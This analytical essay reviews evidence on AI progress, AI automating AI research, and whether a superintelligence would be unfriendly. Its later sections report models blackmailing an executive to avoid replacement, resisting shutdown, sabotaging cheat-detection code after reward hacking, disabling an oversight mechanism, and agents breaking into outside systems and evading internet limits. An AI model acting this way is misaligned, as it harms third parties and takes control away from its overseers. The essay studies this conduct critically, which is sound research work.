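Ability rises by the same amount in each half-year. An index of many tests smooths out jumps in individual test scores because the tests are at different stages. It can also hide differences between skills. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

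Researchers had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as arithmetic with large numbers, that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Scoring each digit separately would show steady progress.

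Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until models passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Usefulness can also jump, because someone who needs the right answer to a sum gets little value from nine correct digits out of ten. A researcher who tracked accuracy on single digits could still have predicted that jump.

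Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more general objection that no known measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a benchmark can show that one system is better than another but not how much better. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by nearly the same number of percentage points from March to July as from July to September, but the odds of success rose 86-fold in the first period and only fourfold in the second. Similarly, Naam reports that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so progress that is linear on the index is exponential when measured by time horizon.

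A single measure can still show whether progress on it has sped up, because its recent growth can be compared with its earlier growth. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. In another analysis, Epoch AI warned that its evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

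Progress may have accelerated again since October 2025, but this shows up mainly in unreleased systems. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models can argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. OpenAI's version of the index shows a much smaller change. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют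 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### From horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, used time horizons to estimate the timing in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. One of its methods starts with the current 80% horizon and assumes a much longer one at which an AI could do all the work of the best programmers. It multiplies the number of doublings between the two by the doubling time to estimate the wait, then shortens the wait to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Repeating this calculation many times with different inputs produces a range of dates.

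The shape of the curve has a large effect. In some runs the doubling time was constant, but in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all future doublings together then take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

A 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, after 21 months instead of 28, and would become infinite after 40 months.

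In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a critique of this model. He showed that starting from an absurdly short horizon hardly delayed the forecasts that used the accelerating curve, so the current abilities of AI had very little influence on them. A starting horizon of one second instead of 16 hours adds nearly 16 doublings, but under the model's formula all the doublings together still can't take more than 40 months. He also argued that the curve fitted past horizons poorly, and that several other curves fitted them about as well but led to very different dates. METR's own comparison supports him on the fit. For systems released up to March 2025, a constant doubling time matched the data much better than a hyperbola, which, like the accelerating curve, reaches infinity in a finite time.

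Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that titotal had found real errors, and the group corrected several of them. But he defended the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and that a horizon doubling at a constant rate never becomes infinite. He also thought that an AI able to do year-long tasks would need few new skills for two-year ones. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is built. But the forecast dates also depend on the bend having already begun and on 10% being the right amount, and the argument doesn't show either.

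The project's newer model, from the end of 2025, links the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. It also simulates how automated programming and research would speed up the growth of effective compute. It still depends on an assumption about whether later doublings are easier.

Early results proved a poor guide to how closely AI progress would follow the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, just a few months behind the curve.

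### Steady progress or the approach to an explosion?

These trends are strong evidence that AI has not already reached a plateau. If progress had stopped at the end of 2024, the best score on Epoch's index would still be near o1's 143, not 166. The trends are weaker evidence against a plateau that starts in 2028, because the record so far would look much the same either way.

These trends also make an early date for superintelligence more likely. But most of them are about equally likely whether an intelligence explosion is coming or progress will stay fast but steady, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Both scenarios predict a straight line on the index and a constant doubling time for horizons until AI is close to taking over AI research.

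The faster progress inside Anthropic is a partial exception, since an approaching explosion makes an acceleration more likely. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of seeing such an acceleration is 60% when an explosion is near and 40% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a probability of 20% to 27%. The second probability can't be very low, because the index also sped up in 2024, when AI did little of the research. That acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and the index then followed a new straight line. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent change. METR attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If METR is right, the acceleration is stronger evidence for an approaching explosion than the benchmark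 scores alone suggest.

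## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Public benchmarks show what AI systems can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they can't show how much those systems speed up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. That evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

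### The laboratories' own records

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

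To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels, so Anthropic's model was rating its own contribution. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which could let them check the ratings.

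Even perfect ratings would not measure speed. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now take none of it. If nothing else changes, the researchers finish their work

1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

The real gain could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks. Claude may also have improved less than the rise since February suggests, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months.

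OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents and dividing by eight hours. An agent that runs around the clock therefore counts as three workdays per day, and 3.1 is roughly what OpenAI would get if each researcher had one such agent. Because the figure measures running time rather than what the agents accomplish, it would double if they took twice as long to do the same jobs.

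According to OpenAI's records, its agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July, as judged by an AI classifier. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

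OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls Anthropic's index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index is good evidence that researchers delegate far more to AI than they did at the start of the year. It makes an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, since AI can't take over research without first reaching a stage where researchers delegate a lot to it. But researchers would delegate just as much if AI gave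 them a single, limited boost, so the index does little to show whether to expect an explosion or fast but steady progress.

### Trials and surveys of productivity

Comparing similar work done with and without AI gives a better measure of speed. In 2025, METR ran a trial of this kind with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

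METR began a follow-up later that year with newer AI tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error included no gain. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The people and tasks that benefit most from AI were therefore likely to be missing. METR decided to change the study's design. The problem will probably get worse as fewer developers are willing to work without AI.

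Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the results. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times from using Claude, including Claude Mythos Preview. There is good reason to distrust such answers, because participants in the first METR trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

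The gains also shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated their own productivity gain at about half that. METR later estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. These figures cover different periods, and the last also reflects changes in computing power and other inputs. Still, anyone who used the amount of code to measure AI progress would greatly overestimate the acceleration.

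### Giving agents a whole research question

In these trials, people had already decided what needed doing. Research also involves choosing what to test and recognising when an idea has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these abilities by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

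One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table differ from the data an AI model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate computing budget. It could search the web, start other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

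The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. The one working on tables tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then changed its goal and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. AI reviewers had also rejected the paper in all ten rounds of review. The agent responded mostly by adding qualifications, and it finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

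Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software. This agent used up its budget in just over two days, but it made many of the same mistakes. It also reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row in one case out of four. Neither paper's scores were close to acceptance, which makes such a high success rate less plausible. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Several of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI is imminent. They disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

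The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how well researchers would have done in six days. It also didn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model, because the company limits what it can do in advanced AI research. The rejections are therefore fairly good evidence that widely available agents couldn't replace AI researchers in mid-2026, but weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2027.

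It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. AI agents have already beaten human experts at several tasks in which a program can score each attempt, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. If most gains come from that sort of optimisation, a self-improvement loop could start before any agent can write a good paper.

Agents may also be better at individual decisions than at managing a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

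### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already contributes enough to keep its own progress accelerating. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if it would continue without any growth in the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires

r × u × 6.5 > 1

The first term, r, is the returns ratio, which here covers all research effort, including computing power. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training efficiency or computing power grows by a factor of 2.7. The last term, u, is how much each additional point on the index adds to research productivity. If r is 1, u has to be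 more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, the acceleration is self-sustaining if switching to the newer model makes Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured u directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If the staff's reported fourfold gain is correct, each point has added

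4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, because 9% is less than 15%. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But they also think the feedback is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. The first row of the table gives the original calculation, and each other row changes one input.

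| Input changed | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 32% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The last row reverses the conclusion, and the tenfold figure is one of the published estimates Cunningham and colleagues list. But research effort has probably sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

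The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the current value could be higher. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six brought the total to four times. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added 18%, which is above the threshold. A METR (2026) research note, which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

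Ramez Naam reads the companies' data more sceptically. He estimates that the research tasks AI can reliably complete inside the companies are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, a higher benchmark score adds less to real research than it appears to, and u could be well below 9%. But his estimate only covers what AI can do with high reliability, and an unreliable agent can still be valuable to a researcher who can quickly check its work.

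Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of its pace of progress as a threshold for concern, and said in 2026 that it had not found one. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times has a margin of error that includes that threshold. Whatever its cause, a doubling would halve the time available to prepare for each new level of capability. But it would not show that a runaway loop had begun, because the similar speed-up on Epoch's index in 2024 led only to faster steady progress.

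*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which a small improvement leads to larger ones once the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. This can happen before any acceleration is visible, and it isn't tied to a particular level of AI capability. A company could therefore be well below Anthropic's threshold when a loop begins.

### Telling an explosion from a one-off gain

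The clearest sign of an early explosion would be each doubling of software efficiency taking less time than the last, while outside inputs grow no faster than before. A one-off productivity gain also shortens the next doubling, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find.

The table shows how this would look in the standard model if software efficiency has been tripling every year, or doubling every 7.6 months, and r and λ are both 1. In the middle column, AI doubles researchers' productivity once, and research effort otherwise grows as before. The last column is an invented example of an explosion in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

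| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed after a one-off gain | Months needed in an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Second | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Third | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 2.3 |

After the first doubling, an observer could not tell which of the two was happening. METR's figure of 1.9 can't distinguish them either, because it compares only two periods. If progress were smooth, the second doubling would help tell them apart, but random variation would lengthen the wait, as in Li and colleagues' calculations.

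Some temporary accelerations would look like an explosion for longer. Cunningham and colleagues call them "growth spurts" and expect them because AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training needs 50.5 units of computing power instead of 100, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.5 units, so progress slows unless AI also starts to improve the other one.

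AI progress could also accelerate only in skills that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Those skills might be enough to keep improving AI software without making AI much better at work that is harder to score. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that current agents are already uneven in this way. A rapid rise in software efficiency would therefore be stronger evidence that superintelligence is approaching if agents also began to do well on open-ended research.

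Observers would need to know what companies put into research as well as what it produces. Some of those inputs can't keep growing as fast as they have recently. For example, the share of research computing power that OpenAI uses to run coding agents can't keep growing 100-fold every six months, because it can't exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such data, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

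A randomised trial could give an earlier warning than the trend in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see one that measures how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. A company could give some of its research teams a new model while others kept the old one, with the same computing power for each team, and compare their results. If the gain per index point stayed above the threshold from one model to the next, the feedback would probably sustain itself. If the gain fell with each new model, the acceleration would be more likely to fade.

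## Evidence that a superintelligence would be unfriendly

An unfriendly superintelligence could harm humanity as a side effect of pursuing another goal, even if it hated nobody. The main arguments for expecting such goals are older than today's AI systems, while most of the relevant experiments and accidents date from 2025 and 2026.

### Instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The sand counter would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't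 count while off. It would also have a reason to resist changes to its goals, because with new goals it might stop counting. More resources and better technology would help it count, as they would help an agent with nearly any other goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people use the second thesis to support three claims of very different strength:

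- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The fear of an AI takeover depends on the claim that an AI would disempower people to gain power, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish it. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI would disempower people to gain power only if it cared very little about them.

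Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Let D(W) measure how well a possible world W satisfies Sia's desires, and let P_A(W) be the probability of that world if she chooses action A. A rational Sia chooses the action with the highest expected value:

value of A = sum over all worlds of D(W) × P_A(W)

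Gallow assumed that D(W) has the same average for every world, is equally likely to fall above or below that average by any given amount, and is independent from one world to the next. Under these assumptions, the difference in value between any two actions is as likely to be positive as negative. If Sia has to choose between taking over a power station and carrying on with a calculation, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

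Gallow did find that in more complicated decisions, Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that give her more choices later. The bias towards more choices can be strong. Suppose someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she cares only about which prize she gets, the first has a 1 in 10 chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

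Being switched off resembles taking the first prize, since it ends all later choices. But a preference for more choices isn't always a preference for survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and get another choice if it survives. The same bias towards more choices makes Sia more likely to play roulette.

He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", although he considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even that item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

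Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a rational agent never has a reason to prefer the smaller range. But in most real choices, each option allows something the other doesn't. Suppose that, with ten possible outcomes, one option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, while an agent that only wants to bring one about should take the second, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. So without knowing something about an agent's goals,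 we can't tell which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world where many powerful agents compete and seeking power is risky. A sudden takeoff is more likely than a gradual one to give a single system a good chance of near-absolute power, so the argument is strongest for the sudden version of the claim.

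Even then, the agent might hold back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, because they may value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly. Whether an AI would do the same depends on its final goals.

### The counting argument

The counting argument is meant to show that an AI's final goals would probably be bad. It concerns "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. In a report on the subject, Carlsmith reasoned that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it has a reason to behave well until training ends. Since there are more possible schemers than honest systems, training should tend to produce a schemer unless something favours honesty.

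Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. One experiment trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs as examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions give wrong answers to other problems. Yet the network learned to add pairs that were not among those examples.

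Networks can also learn bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, so training evidently doesn't select at random from the solutions that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if nobody has a reason to favour one. Under this rule, the probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at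 random, 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process, and for an AI's goals that process is training.

A defender of the counting argument, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, replies that one should count networks rather than the functions they compute. Many more settings of a large network produce a simple rule such as addition than a complicated one, so on a proper count we should expect the network to learn to add. But the same count doesn't favour good goals. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal, so its answers don't reveal which goal it has, and the simplest possible goal probably has nothing to do with human welfare.

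This reply assumes that the AI already understands its situation and plans far ahead. The commenter concedes that the counting argument provides negligible evidence if such scheming isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons. A simpler AI is easier to correct. In one video game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem.

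Another defender argues that minds with friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable list of possible minds. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replies in its discussion that most possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce a creature without legs, yet evolution often produces legs. Nobody knows whether AI training favours concern for people as strongly as evolution favours legs.

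Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge by itself. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but is not evidence that it won't happen. They offer some separate evidence, such as the tendency of neural networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but that evidence seems too indirect to support odds of 1,000 to 1.

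### How close do an AI's goals have to be?

Nobody expects training to reproduce human values perfectly. Thorstad points out that an AI slightly too enthusiastic about green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that people's values already differ. If an AI's values fell within the human range, its control of the future might be no worse than some other person's.

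Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile". Without the dislike of boredom, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. But AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, much as a person writing down a list of values might leave out the dislike of boredom.

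Her comparison works best if the training data show what people actually value. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger, doubts that they do. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and a system can earn high ratings by telling people what they want to hear. If slaveholders had supplied the ratings, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. More data of the same kind would not correct this error.

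Grace also questions whether AI systems will pursue goals as relentlessly as the theory assumes. An AI could run a company's accounts or tidy a house by following many learned habits, without looking for new ways to control the world. Customers may prefer such systems because they are more predictable. An AI whose goals are limited to its current task also has less reason to gather resources for the distant future. However, developers now have a reason to train for longer-term planning, because they are building agents that can work for days.

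The blogger's own estimate shows how much the disagreement depends on training. He gives a 90% chance that people build the relevant AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves it dangerously misaligned, a 30% chance that better methods then fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. If a takeoff were too fast for anyone to react to a near miss, the 40% factor would drop out and the product would be 6.5%. The reply accuses him of the multiple stage fallacy, because better methods would be more likely to fail if ordinary training had already failed.

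### Experiments on deception and self-protection

Theory does little to narrow the probability that a superintelligence would be unfriendly, so the behaviour of existing models is important evidence. Misbehaviour in these models could point to the same problem in a superintelligence, but the main alternative explanation is flawed training that developers can correct in time.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement. In one version, Claude Opus 4 considered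 whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then told the models explicitly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of the original behaviour. But Palisade later found other models and prompts for which explicit instructions didn't eliminate the resistance.

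In another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned full marks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

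This is the most worrying of the three results because the training resembled Anthropic's normal methods and the harm spread well beyond the original fault. It also fits the rival explanation, since a known fault in the training tasks caused it. The blackmail and shutdown results depend so heavily on the wording and the situation that they are weak evidence of lasting hostile goals. They are better evidence that current training does not yet make models safe in all circumstances.

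*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) mainly argues that the case for catastrophe cannot be tested, but it also notes that such misbehaviour is recognisably human. Blackmail and cheating are common in the text that models learn from, whereas the theory the paper criticises predicts alien goals. This is a good point against the idea that a model's goals are a random draw, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a superintelligence with ordinary human vices could be extremely dangerous.

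### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. In his longest "sentence", 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. The videos also showed that trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

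Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and describe models in terms of beliefs and intentions without a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Some of the experiments also come close to asking for the behaviour. In one well-known study, researchers instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and told it that nothing else mattered. After the model encountered information that its developers wanted something different, it sometimes disabled a mechanism for overseeing it.

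Such a test can show that a model is capable of scheming, but not that it tends to scheme without encouragement. Models' written reasoning isn't conclusive either, because it can leave out the real cause of their behaviour. When researchers gave models a hint that changed their answers, the models mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. Written reasoning therefore can't prove whether a model planned to deceive someone, even when it discusses doing so.

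Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk, and they give reasons why scheming is possible in principle. Their criticism weakens the evidence for scheming but doesn't provide evidence against it. The criticism also applies less to studies with good controls of the kind they recommend, such as Palisade's comparison of different instructions and the MacDiarmid team's comparison of training methods.

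### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had written a scenario to tempt them into doing so. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

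Anthropic disclosed in the same month that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The earliest break-in was in April. In September, according to OpenAI, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

Poor security explains how these agents could reach outside systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they did. An agent told to attack a practice target may not realise that it has reached a real one. In the Hugging Face case, METR's finding points to training that rewards high scores so strongly that agents look for ways to influence or predict the scoring. Such an incident would be likely whether or not a future superintelligence was going to be unfriendly. If, to use invented numbers, its probability is 90% if the superintelligence would be unfriendly and 75% if it wouldn't,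 the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

An interest in the score was enough to lead the agents to break into another company's computers, without any desire for power. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it supports Thorstad's middle claim that many agents would pursue power. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. A superintelligence that cared mainly about its score might pursue that much, since it would have a reason to take control of the scoring and stop anyone from changing it back.

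### Can developers correct the failures?

Some of the same research has produced effective remedies. The MacDiarmid team found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, though the model still learned to cheat. Apparently it no longer associated cheating with bad character in general. Ordinary safety training worked less well. It made the model behave in conversations that resembled the training, but much of the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent.

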